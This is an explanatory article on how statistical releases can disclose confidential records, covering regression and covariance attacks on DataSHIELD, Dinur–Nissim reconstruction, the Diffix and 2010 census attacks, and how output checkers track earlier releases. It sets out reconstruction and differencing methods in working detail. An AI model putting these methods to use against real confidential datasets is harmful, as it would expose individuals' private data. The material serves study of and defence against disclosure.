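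In *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, Ritchie (2019) argues that linear regression coefficients carry no substantive risk in realistic environments. He attributes contrary findings to institutions' perceptions, confusion between a regression's quality and its disclosure risk, or failure to identify the source of the risk. Vogel, of the statistical office for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, is more cautious. He studied the disclosure that can occur because a regression line passes through the averages of its variables, and concluded that preventing it requires checking every variable in the model.

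Ritchie's argument is convincing for a typical published table of coefficients, but not for everything a regression program can print. He says that recovering an added record generally requires knowing all of the other people's explanatory variables. But the algebra uses those variables only through X'X, which anyone can calculate from the covariance matrix and the residual variance. In the example with 21 people, withholding the intercept would hide the newcomer's income, but the two covariance matrices would still reveal that the newcomer is 60.

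### Many regressions on one server

Ritchie's assumption about researchers' intentions suits remote desktops better than remote servers. In *Protecting confidentiality in statistical analysis outputs from a virtual data centre*, O'Keefe, Westcott and colleagues (2013) see no need to guard against malicious attacks such as "massively repeated regressions" when approved researchers can already view the records.

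Their work draws on O'Keefe and Chipperfield's 2013 review of attacks on fully automated analysis systems. The review lists six main ways that results can disclose data: individual values, statistics based on few records, statistics dominated by one record, differencing, algebraic relationships and excessive precision. The single-person variable falls under statistics based on few records, even though the full regression may cover 20,000 people.

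A remote server can run each analysis on a random 95% of the records. If it draws a new sample each time, the samples for two regressions on the same 20,000 people will differ by about 1,900 people, which hides the effect of adding one more. *Differentially Private Significance Tests for Regression Coefficients* (2017) cites O'Keefe and Chipperfield for the point that servers usually coarsen or perturb their outputs.

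An attacker can also use permitted regressions to work out the results of one that the server has refused to run. Gomatam and colleagues show this with a matrix of cross-products, which contains the same kind of totals as X'X and X'y, but with each variable measured from its average. The matrix determines every possible regression among its variables. The attacker can fill it in one entry at a time by regressing each variable on each of the others. For example, if the slope of income on age is 0.5 and the squared deviations of age sum to 2,000, the cross-product of income and age is 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000.

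Requiring a minimum number of explanatory variables does not help, because larger regressions also supply enough equations to solve for the cross-products. To hide one cross-product, the server has to refuse every regression that includes both variables. Even then, the other cross-products limit its possible values. If income and house value have a correlation of 0.9, and so do house value and medical spending, the correlation between income and medical spending must be at least 0.62. This kind of attack reveals a relationship between variables rather than a record, but an attacker may be able to use it to predict a person's medical spending.

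Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011), in *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, combined commonly available background information with simple regressions to reveal sensitive values in real data from a German survey of establishments. An agency can easily block such an attack once it knows about it, but Bleninger and colleagues warn that there may be many other routes, not all of them obvious.

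### Small hospitals and shared totals

In a federated analysis, several institutions keep their own records and share only summaries, which software combines into a joint result. For regressions, the summary is often the Gram matrix, X'X. When each institution shares its own matrix, a recipient can obtain the totals for a very small group without subtracting one result from another.

If the variables can take any value, X'X does not determine the records. Suppose a hospital has two patients and reports that the squares of their measurements sum to 25. The measurements could be 3 and 4, 5 and 0, or any other pair with the same sum of squares. But if each measurement must be 0 or 1 and the squares sum to 1, one patient has a 1 and the other has a 0.

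Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, found a case like this in public data on COVID-19 tests. A cardiology site had three patients and three yes/no variables: a positive test, being male, and a drive-through test. Its Gram matrix was:

| | Positive | Male | Drive-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Male | 0 | 1 | 0 |
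| Drive-through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal shows that one patient tested positive, one was male and nobody used the drive-through. The zero where "positive" meets "male" shows that these were different patients. So the three patients were a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. Only the order of the rows is missing. A quarter of the sites in the dataset had four patients or fewer.

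Hanada and colleagues also simulated sites with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 yes/no variables. Software searching for records that matched the exact Gram matrix often found the true ones, especially at the smallest sites. Adding moderate random noise to the matrix reduced the chance of recovering all of a site's records to almost zero.

### The covariance attack on DataSHIELD

Larger samples are also vulnerable if the analyst can supply their own data. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, demonstrated this on DataSHIELD, open-source software for federated analysis of health and social data. DataSHIELD returned averages and covariances and let analysts upload lists of numbers to the server that held the records.

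The simplest list to upload would contain a 1 for one patient and a 0 for everyone else. Its covariance with body mass index (BMI) is the patient's BMI minus the average, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of patients. If 250 patients have an average BMI of 27 and the covariance is 0.0201, the patient's BMI is 27 + 249 × 0.0201, or about 32. DataSHIELD blocked this list because it required each value of a two-valued variable to appear at least three times.

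Huth and colleagues used lists of random numbers instead, which passed the checks. If the known list is z and the hidden variable is x, the covariance reveals the sum of their products:

z'x = (n − 1) × covariance(x, z) + n × average(x) × average(z)

Each list gives one linear equation in the n hidden values, and random lists are almost certain to be linearly independent. With 250 lists, Huth and colleagues recovered all 250 BMI values in a synthetic test dataset, with no error larger than about 2 × 10⁻¹². Every covariance used data from all 250 patients, so a much higher minimum sample size would not have stopped them.

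Platforms that return only regression coefficients can have the same weakness. An analyst who regresses the hidden variable on a known list can multiply the slope by the list's variance to get the covariance of the two. Random noise doesn't prevent the attack if the number of queries is unlimited, because the attacker can repeat the attack and average the results. Karr and colleagues suggest returning the same noise every time someone repeats a query, but an attacker who uses new random lists each time would be making different queries.

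Huth and colleagues worked with DataSHIELD's developers to identify the risky functions. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, describe a default setting that blocks functions used in known inference attacks, including the one Huth and colleagues used to upload their lists. The default still permits functions that analysts could use to create two subsets differing by one record, and the minimum subset size, three by default, does not prevent this. Data holders can choose a stricter setting that blocks those functions too.

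Avraam and colleagues also say the summaries DataSHIELD returns can include score vectors and information matrices, which are intermediate results from fitting a model. For a linear regression, these contain essentially the same information as X'X and X'y. An analyst who obtained them for two samples differing by one person could therefore recover that person's record by subtraction.

DataSHIELD's remaining protection depends largely on knowing who its users are. It records every command, so a data holder can investigate afterwards and impose sanctions. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious analyst with authorised access might recreate some individual data through a series of unusual calculations, but reports no known case of such an attack.

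## Reconstructing a whole dataset from many statistics

Huth and colleagues' attack on DataSHIELD relied on exact answers. A service could try to stop such attacks by adding a small error to each answer. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who collects many of these slightly wrong counts can still recover almost everyone's secret.

### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

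A database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for having an illness and 0 for not having it. The attacker knows who is in the database and can ask how many people in a chosen group have the illness. Each answer is within E of the true count. If the groups are chosen at random and E is well below the square root of n, roughly n log n answers are provably enough for an efficient program to recover, with high probability, all but a small fraction of the bits.

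*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) begins with a slower attack that has a simpler proof. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of n bits that agrees with every answer to within E. Such a list exists because the true one qualifies.

If there are 100 people and E is 5, a candidate list that is wrong about more than 20 people must either miss more than 10 who are ill or include more than 10 who are healthy. If it misses more than 10, the group made up of exactly those people has a true count of more than 10, but the candidate's count is 0. No answer can be within 5 of both, so the candidate fails. The same reasoning applies to healthy people listed as ill. Any list that survives is therefore right about at least 80 people.

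A hundred people form about 10³⁰ groups, far too many to ask about. In the faster attack, the attacker forms random groups, in effect tossing a coin for each person. If a candidate dataset is wrong about d people, a group typically includes about half of them. People wrongly listed as healthy lower the candidate's count and people wrongly listed as ill raise it, so the mistakes partly cancel. The gap between the candidate's count and the true one is still typically at least √d/2, or about 22 for a candidate that is wrong about 2,000 people out of 10,000. Errors of 2 or 3 in the released counts are too small to hide that gap, but errors of 100, the square root of 10,000, would nearly always hide it.

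With 100 people and E equal to 1, 300 answers are almost certain to rule out every candidate that is wrong about 20 or more people. Such a candidate has at most a 74% chance of surviving one random group, and the groups are independent, so its chance of surviving all 300 is below 1 in 10³⁹. There are only about 10³⁰ candidates, so the chance that any of the bad ones survives is less than one in a billion. Doubling the number of people squares the number of candidates, but doubling the number of answers squares each bad candidate's tiny chance of survival, so the number of answers only has to grow in proportion to n.

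The logarithm comes from making the search practical. No computer can check 10³⁰ lists one at a time, so the attacker lets each person's value be any fraction between 0 and 1, solves for the fractions, and rounds them. The proof must then rule out a fine grid of values for each person. With about n values per person there are nⁿ candidates, and ruling them out takes a number of answers proportional to n log n. A sharper analysis removes the logarithm, and Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues state the theorem without it. They also show that the number of people the attacker gets wrong is at most a constant times E². An error of 10 therefore protects at most a constant times 100 people, whether the database has 100,000 people or a million.

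Larger errors can defeat this attack without protecting anyone properly. A service could choose a random half of the database, answer every question from that half, and scale up the results. The errors would be around √n or a little more. No attacker could learn the secrets of people in the unused half, but the service might still expose everyone in the half it used.

### Solving for the secrets with a linear program

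Software finds the fractions by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves minimising a sum while satisfying linear constraints. Dinur and Nissim's version allows any values that agree with every answer to within E. A later version, by Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, minimises the total disagreement with the answers, so a few very wrong answers have little effect on the result. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, an efficient attack is still possible when only 75% of the answers have small errors.

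Here is the later version for four patients, of whom A and C are ill. The service refuses to answer queries about fewer than two people, and three of its ten answers are off by one. The last two columns show the difference between each answer and the count in a candidate dataset.

| Group | True count | Answer | If A and C are ill | If A, B and C are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
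| A, C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total disagreement | | | 3 | 5 |

The attacker doesn't know which answers are wrong. Adding B to the list of ill patients explains two of the wrong answers but conflicts with four of the correct ones. Fractional values also fit worse than the true ones. If A and B each count as half a patient, for example, the total disagreement is 4. The smallest total the program can reach is 3, and only the true values produce it.

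With four patients, the attacker could try all 16 lists, but a linear program remains fast even with hundreds or thousands of unknowns. It also works on statistics other than counts, as long as the attacker can turn them into approximate linear equations about the secret. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) defines this family of attacks by that condition.

### Averaging away random noise

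Services that make their answers inexact usually add random noise with an average of zero. If a service draws new noise each time, an attacker can repeat the same query and average the noise away. The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the noise.

*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants to know the status of one customer's loan. The attacker asks how many loans in a group have a certain status, then asks again with that customer left out. If each answer has noise with a variance of 10, the difference between the two has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The attacker must distinguish a difference of 1 from a difference of 0, so one pair of answers is almost useless. But averaging k pairs divides the standard deviation by √k. With 500 pairs it is 0.2, and the attacker will be right more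 than 99% of the time.

If the service reuses its noise for repeated questions, as Karr and colleagues suggest, the attacker can get new noise by describing the same people in different words. To prevent that, the service can make the noise depend on the records in the group instead of the wording of the question.

A reconstruction attack gets around this too, because it never has to ask about the same group twice. Each person belongs to about half of the random groups, so the attacker can use every answer to help estimate every secret. If the attacker fits the values by least-squares regression, each recovered value has a standard error of about 2σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of answers, which has to be well above n. With a σ of 4 and 3,500 answers, the standard error is 0.14, and a value has to be off by 0.5 before it rounds to the wrong bit.

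That formula does not include the size of the database. The theorem's √n limit applies to errors of any kind, including those chosen to mislead the attacker. Independent noise is a weaker defence, and an attacker who is allowed enough different questions can overcome it even when it is larger than √n.

### The attack on Diffix

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, carried out what they believe was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system designed to protect privacy. The system, Aircloak's Diffix, let analysts ask an unlimited number of statistical questions about a confidential database. It hid small counts, restricted the query language and added noise. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

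Diffix hindered reconstruction mainly by adding a layer of noise, with a standard deviation of 1, for each condition in a query. An attacker who picked out a random group of 100 people one by one would need about 100 conditions, so the total noise would have a standard deviation of about 10.

Cohen and Nissim needed short conditions that each selected an almost random half of the records, and built them from the customers' identification numbers. Each query multiplied the number by a prime, raised the product to a power, and tested one digit of the result. For example, a query could multiply by 2, take the square root and include the customer if the third decimal digit is below 5. For customer 2501, the result is √5002, or 70.72482, so the customer is included because the third decimal digit is 4. For customer 2502, the result is √5004, or 70.73896, so the customer is left out because the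 digit is 8. They produced 3,500 different queries by varying the prime, the power, the digit and the test.

The target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. The attack assumed knowledge of the loans' identification numbers and aimed to find out which loans had a particular status. It covered four ranges of identification numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and used 3,500 queries for each range. Although Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, the linear program classified all 455 loans correctly.

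An attacker may not need to know the identification numbers. In a simulation of Diffix, Cohen and Nissim applied the same method to a range of 100 possible numbers, of which 12 belonged to customers. They found 11 of the 12, with no false positives.

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues recount how Dick, Joseph and Schutzman got around this ban in 2020 to attack a database of taxi rides. The attack used the latitude where each ride began, whose last few digits are practically random. Diffix didn't treat latitude as identifying, partly because many rides had a latitude of zero. The attack recovered whether passengers had paid by cash or card with more than 95% accuracy. It also recovered about 90% of social security numbers in full by solving for one digit at a time. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding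 functions.

*When the signal is in the noise* (2018) exploits a weakness in repeatable noise in a separate attack on Diffix. Cohen and Nissim's method depended on choosing which people an answer included. A later version of Diffix, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), no longer lets analysts do this.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published detailed statistics from the 2010 census, so nobody had to query the data to get them. Many were for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. Before producing the tables, the Bureau had protected the records by swapping, or exchanging some households' records with those of similar households nearby. It published exact counts from the swapped file but considered the file itself too sensitive to release.

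In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a team of mostly current and former Census Bureau staff tried to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity in that file from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

Reconstructing the records for the smallest census blocks takes no computing. For example, a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, each published count is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a system of linear equations with whole-number solutions. Abowd and colleagues used commercial optimisation software to find a solution for every block and tract in the country.

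A solution that fits the tables might still be wrong, as with the artificial datasets that Elliot and colleagues fitted to regression coefficients. So Abowd and colleagues also calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. They found that 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. In one of these, an Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables leave only one way to assign four white and twelve Black residents to the known sexes and age groups. Anyone can check whether a block has only one solution from the published tables, so an attacker would know which blocks they had solved.

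These results use exact ages up to 21 and age bands above that, mostly two to five years wide, because the block tables give no more detail for adults. With ages grouped this way, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the real, unswapped census responses. When Abowd and colleagues required the exact age to match, the rate fell to 46.6%.

The reconstructed records have no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to lists of named people. One list came from commercial data bought around 2010. The other came from the census itself, to represent an attacker with very accurate information. Each link attached a race and ethnicity to a name. With the commercial list, they made 166 million links, of which 68 million, or 41%, had the right person, race and ethnicity. With the census list, 209 million of 268 million links were right, or 78%.

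### Whether guessing does as well

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Census Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. The Bureau was then reporting a match rate of 46.48% with exact ages.

"The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment" simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then drew ages and sexes at random. The drawn age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance match rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's. The paper also notes that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. That pattern fits lucky guesses, which are more common in large blocks,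 whereas reconstruction should work best in small ones.

They concede that guessing does badly in the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, randomly guessed ages and sexes were right 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% of people on all four characteristics. They attribute the Bureau's remaining errors mainly to age, since someone who knows only a five-year band will guess the exact age correctly about a fifth of the time. They say a published table can easily be rearranged into individual records that are almost perfectly accurate apart from exact age, but their main claim is that this is not a realistic threat.

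Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. The later finding about unique solutions rebuts this for 97 million people. The whole country can have an astronomical number of reconstructions, because exact ages and the other 30% of blocks can vary, while a particular block still has only one when ages are grouped into bands.

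Abowd and colleagues argue that national totals are the wrong test, though they accept that guessing produces similar ones. Suppose nine residents of a block are white and one is Asian. Guessing "white" for everybody is right nine times out of ten, and it would still be right for any of the nine who had never filled in the form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* likewise argues that inferring a block's majority race isn't an attack, because the Bureau intends people to be able to do it. The guess always fails for the Asian resident, whose race an attacker can learn only because the tables include that resident's record.

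The team therefore looked separately at people who differed from their block's majority in race or ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with one solution. These are the shares of links that were right:

| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Vulnerable group, commercial list | Vulnerable group, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
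| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's majority | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The first two columns support Ruggles and Van Riper, since with the commercial list an attacker would have done better by guessing the majority. The last two columns are strong evidence of disclosure for a much smaller group of 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population. The team could link 2.4 million of them to the accurate list and was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial list, it was correct for 560,000.

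Ruggles, replying to a commentator, said that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were incorrect. That argument holds for exact ages, but not for blocks where only one set of records fits the published statistics. Even in those blocks, the attacker can be certain only about the swapped file. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, which the Bureau swapped most heavily, 74% of the swapped file's records match the real responses.

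The two sides also disagree about how much harm this could do. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that census answers are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that similar attacks could reveal that someone is in a same-sex marriage or has an adopted child, though they did not try to reconstruct such information.

### Number, precision and independence

Cohen and Nissim ran simulations to find out how many answers an attacker needs. For 100 records and noise with a standard deviation of 4, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 answers and 99% at 2,050. The size of the database made little difference. The census attack also improved as the team used more tables. With 32 sets of tables, 82.9 million people lived in blocks with only one solution. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised that total by 14.3 million.

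Less precise answers make the reconstruction less accurate, but gradually. With 2,550 answers in the simulations, accuracy fell below 99% when the noise reached a standard deviation of 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. Abowd and colleagues tried stronger protection on the 2010 census data. After they swapped 5% of households, about 97% of the links for the vulnerable group were still correct, and after they swapped half, more than 76% were. The Bureau's system for the 2020 census, which adds noise under a framework called differential privacy, reduced the share of correct links to about 22%, roughly what an attacker would achieve by guessing in proportion to the block's mix.

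More statistics help an attacker only if they add independent equations. For inhabited areas, the 34 sets of tables contain 5 billion linearly independent statistics, about 16 for each resident. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues note that counts of people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, generally allow reconstruction. These groups overlap in many ways, so each count constrains others. A histogram puts each person in exactly one group and provides no such constraints. Further census block tables with the same age bands would not have revealed anyone's exact age.

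Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, conclude that releasing data products accurate enough for unlimited analyses is mathematically equivalent to releasing the confidential data. Researchers have since studied reconstruction when an agency publishes only limited statistics, as in *Generate-then-Verify* (2025).

The 2026 US government order that prompted Dwork's brewery example bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from protecting their statistics with noise, Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Without noise, the Census Bureau has to rely more on publishing fewer or less detailed statistics, and Wang reports that data for redistricting and other uses may shrink.

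## How output checkers keep track of earlier releases

To stop readers from subtracting one release from another, a checker must know what has already been released. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure laboratories where approved researchers use confidential records from the US Census Bureau and other agencies. They have detailed rules for tracking earlier releases. Elliot and colleagues wrote that nobody checks different researchers' outputs together, but the US rules at least require researchers to try to do so.

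### One request

To take results out, a researcher submits the results, a memo describing the samples behind them, and a set of supporting counts, according to the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). An administrator at the laboratory helps prepare the request and sends it to a disclosure avoidance officer at the Bureau's headquarters. The officer can release the files, ask for changes, or refer the request to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board.

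Every sample must have the same label in the memo and the results. In its 2023 handbook on disclosure methods, the U.S. Census Bureau defines a sample as the records an analysis used, after the software dropped any with missing values. It suggests labels that show how samples are related. If a later request uses part of Sample 1, the researcher might call that part Sample 1a.

The researcher counts the people, households or firms in each sample, and in each category whose estimate they want to publish. Business data also need a test for whether one or two large firms dominate the figures. The officer sees the exact counts, but the published counts are rounded. Samples of 12,345 and 12,346 people would both be published as 12,500, so only the officer could tell that they differ by one.

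The researcher must then do the same for every implicit sample. The usual minimum is three, but for tax data it rises to 10 for a single state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code. An implicit sample can arise within a request or between a new request and an old one. Suppose a project has already released the average employment of a set of workplaces and now wants to release the average for those with at least 100 workers. The new memo must include counts for the workplaces with fewer than 100 workers. Researchers must also look for overlaps with official publications and other teams' projects.

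Changing the definition of a variable can have the same effect as changing the sample. If a researcher regresses wages on "some college or higher" and then on "college degree or higher", the people with some college but no degree form an implicit group, and the Bureau requires a count of that group. This rule would also catch the attack that uses "97 or younger" and "96 or younger" to isolate one 97-year-old.

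### Five samples, nine counts

The 2023 handbook includes an example in which a researcher runs the same regression on five samples of firms, labelled E, F, G, H and J. Four implicit samples result. The counts here are invented:

| Sample | Firms | Count |
|---|---|---|
| E | All firms | 6,000 |
| F | Firms with one site | 5,200 |
| G | Manufacturers | 1,500 |
| H | Firms with one site, in the ten most populous states | 2,900 |
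| J | Firms with several sites, in the ten most populous states | 798 |
| E − F | Firms with several sites | 800 |
| E − G | Firms outside manufacturing | 4,500 |
| F − H | Firms with one site, in other states | 2,300 |
| E − F − J | Firms with several sites, in other states | 2 |

Comparing the samples two at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because subtracting one sample from another always leaves at least 800 firms. It appears only when someone subtracts both F and J from E, which leaves two firms. The researcher could solve the problem by dropping the numerical results for J.

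Sample G overlaps with F, but neither contains the other, because some manufacturers have several sites and some firms with one site aren't manufacturers. The Bureau calls this "two-way traffic" and uses it as a test: if each sample has observations that the other lacks, it considers that the pair creates no implicit sample. If instead all 750 observations in sample B are among the 1,270 in sample A, subtraction isolates the other 520.

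A later release can undo that protection. Another of the handbook's examples has 100 firms, of which 48 are employers and 30 are large. These figures don't reveal how many large firms have no employees. If the researcher adds a sample of the 27 large employers, subtraction shows that three large firms have none.

Two-way traffic can also fail to protect confidentiality when there are only two samples. Suppose two samples share 499 people, and each includes one person the other lacks. Subtracting one sample's total income from the other's gives the difference between those two people's incomes, so either of them could use their own income to calculate the other's. There is no implicit sample here under the test, although an officer who noticed the overlap could still ask for more information.

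Researchers can usually leave out the counts for an implicit sample unless they want to release the same estimates for both of the samples that create it. This is reasonable for ordinary tables of coefficients but less safe if they also release the full covariance matrices, because two regressions with different outcomes may share explanatory variables, and an attacker could subtract one sample's totals for those variables from the other's. The other exception covers results that give only the sign and statistical significance of an estimate.

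The Bureau also advises researchers not to settle on a sample too early. If the sample in their next request differs from the first by only a few people, the officer might have to refuse the new results.

### Limits on volume

Counts for implicit samples do little to prevent a reconstruction attack, which can succeed even if every group is large. The Bureau therefore also limits the number of estimates. A coefficient and its standard error together count as one estimate. A test statistic, a sample size and a cell of a covariance matrix each count as one, and a graph with 40 plotted points counts as 40. For a regression with 30 coefficients, releasing the full covariance matrix adds 435 estimates to the original 30, so the limit discourages researchers from requesting the output that would help an attacker most.

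Under the U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 handbook, an officer could approve up to 5,000 estimates across related requests, provided that the main sample had at least 30 people, households or firms for each estimate. A sample of 60,000 people would therefore allow 2,000 estimates, and only samples of at least 150,000 could reach the cap of 5,000.

A request that exceeds either limit goes to the Disclosure Review Board, which may still approve it. Officers can also refer requests within both limits, such as one with 100 regression estimates for a group of 500 people inside a sample of 500,000.

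The 2023 version keeps both numbers but has more detailed rules for tracking. It makes researchers responsible for describing how their samples relate to their project's past releases. It counts an extra standard error for the same coefficient as half an estimate, and does not count figures that readers could calculate from others. A corrected estimate counts again, as it did in 2021. The 2023 version also says that evading the limits by "slightly altering samples" can lead to rejection. In February 2026, the Census Bureau again told researchers that it tracks output cumulatively and that they cannot avoid the Board's review by splitting a request.

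These limits are strict compared with what a reconstruction needs. The tables used in the 2010 census attack contained about 16 independent statistics per resident, nearly 500 times the rate of one for every 30 people. However, each project has its own count. If 30 projects used the same 60,000 people and each released 2,000 estimates, the total would be one estimate per person. That could be enough to solve for one unknown value per person if the estimates were exact, linear and independent. Real estimates are mostly regression coefficients rounded to four significant digits, so an attacker would need considerably more. The limits also do not prevent simple differencing.

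### Why officers prefer signs and stars

Researchers can avoid most of these rules by replacing a number with its sign and its level of statistical significance. For example, "+**" means a coefficient is positive and significant at the two-star level. This kind of output generally doesn't count towards the volume limits. If a request contains only this kind of output, the officer usually needs only the size of each sample and can approve the request faster.

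Releasing only a coefficient's sign and significance stars is safer than releasing its value because it gives away less information. A positive coefficient rounded to four significant digits can take 9,000 values between one power of ten and the next, while a sign with up to three stars has only eight possible combinations. Adding one person to a large sample will often change the fourth digit but rarely the sign or the number of stars.

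Signs and stars also leave the researcher free to change the sample later, so the Bureau recommends them for conference talks and for checks that a result holds under other assumptions. But a researcher who writes that two results "are similar" reveals something about their size, and the officer will treat the unreleased result like any other number.

### Rules and judgement

The US centres enforce minimum counts strictly, but exceeding a volume limit only leads to a closer review. British environments generally give checkers more discretion, under the principles-based approach.

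Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, argue that a principles-based system is safer and more efficient than a rules-based one. Under a rules-based system, the same threshold has to protect people and let useful research through, so raising it protects people better but blocks more useful research. Under a principles-based system, the threshold can be high because researchers can request exceptions.

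Checkers can also refuse a result that meets the threshold. Alves and Ritchie give the example of a table showing that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a genetic marker. A rule requiring at least three men would allow the percentage because it is based on 20, but a person can work out that two of the men have the marker. Alves and Ritchie acknowledge that there is little evidence on which approach costs less.

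In a 2016 survey, 12 research data centres were evenly divided between the two approaches. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) report in *Understanding output checking* that by 2020 most European centres described themselves as principles-based, with France an exception.

Checkers with more discretion don't necessarily pay more attention to earlier releases. In *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, Ritchie (2023) tells checkers generally not to look up earlier releases unless they suspect that several contain nearly identical results. This follows from his view that research outputs carry very little risk, so checkers should release them unless they could plausibly harm someone. Sometimes a checker may accept a known differencing risk. For instance, if doctors adopt a new classification of a disease, comparing results under the old and new systems could isolate a few patients. Ritchie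 treats the choice between requiring the old classification and accepting the risk as a policy decision for senior staff.

### How long checking takes

Individual checks are usually short, at OpenSAFELY and elsewhere. In France, researchers could have 20 outputs checked before paying, at an average of 30 minutes each. The Dutch service charged nothing for output that staff could check in less than half an hour. Researchers can wait far longer than the check takes. The Census Bureau tells them to allow at least six weeks for a typical request, and longer if it goes to the Board.

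Ritchie estimates that 90% of requests are routine and need no special skill to check. Another 9% need some judgement, and 1% involve a kind of statistic that the checker hasn't seen before. He gives no data for these figures.

Those times would not be possible if checkers compared each new result with everything released before. Green and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of earlier outputs, or to its square if the checker considers pairs of them and its cube for sets of three. An archive of 10,000 outputs contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Checking only the pairs, at one second each, would take a year and a half without a break. Yet if samples E, F and J in the earlier example had arrived in separate requests, a checker would need to consider pairs to find the two firms.

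Centres therefore decide which outputs are reasonable to compare, such as the same researcher's recent work. Green and colleagues call this a subjective choice that depends on the centre's attitude to risk and on the cost of computing.

### What SACRO automates

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is free software that automates some of the routine work of output checking. A researcher puts the word "acro" in front of an ordinary command for a table or regression. The software runs the command, then checks whether each table cell contains at least ten people, the default minimum, and whether a few large values dominate a total. For regressions, it requires at least ten more observations than coefficients. The researcher can have the software blank out cells that fail, or can request an exception. A human checker makes the final decision.

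Preen and colleagues stress that a pass means only that an output has met minimum standards. In one of their examples, a regression with 811 observations and four coefficients passes because the difference between those two numbers is 807. If the researcher dropped one observation and reran the regression, the difference would be 806, and the software would pass that output too, without comparing it to the first.

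As of 2024, SACRO did not check for differencing, for two reasons. Centres often have no clear rules about which outputs to compare, so there is little to program. The software also tests each result as the researcher produces it, and comparing results afterwards would require finding the other outputs and knowing much more about them. Preen and colleagues note that fully automated, rules-based systems have the same weakness. They were working on ways to flag possible differencing within a research session and to build a library of past outputs.

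To compare outputs, software also needs information about what the variables mean. Green and colleagues imagine one table showing that the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 is €25,000, and another showing that it is €35,000 among people aged 18 to 24. A person sees immediately that a 24-year-old earns €35,000. Software can detect this only if someone has recorded that the first age range lies inside the second, and researchers create new categories all the time.

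### Two teams, years apart

The hardest case for all these methods is two teams that don't know about each other. Suppose one team uses tax records to study a state's piano tuners and publishes their average income, $41,240, for about 300 people. Seven years later, another team studies the same year's records but leaves out anyone over 80, which excludes only one tuner. It publishes an average of $40,910, also for about 300 people.

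If the first sample had exactly 300 people, the older tuner's income was 300 × 41,240 − 299 × 40,910, or $139,910. Because the averages are rounded to four significant digits, that figure could be off by about $3,000 either way. Readers also don't know the exact count, because a published figure of 300 could mean anything from about 275 to 325. Even so, someone who knows that only one tuner was over 80 can place that person's income between about $129,000 and $151,000.

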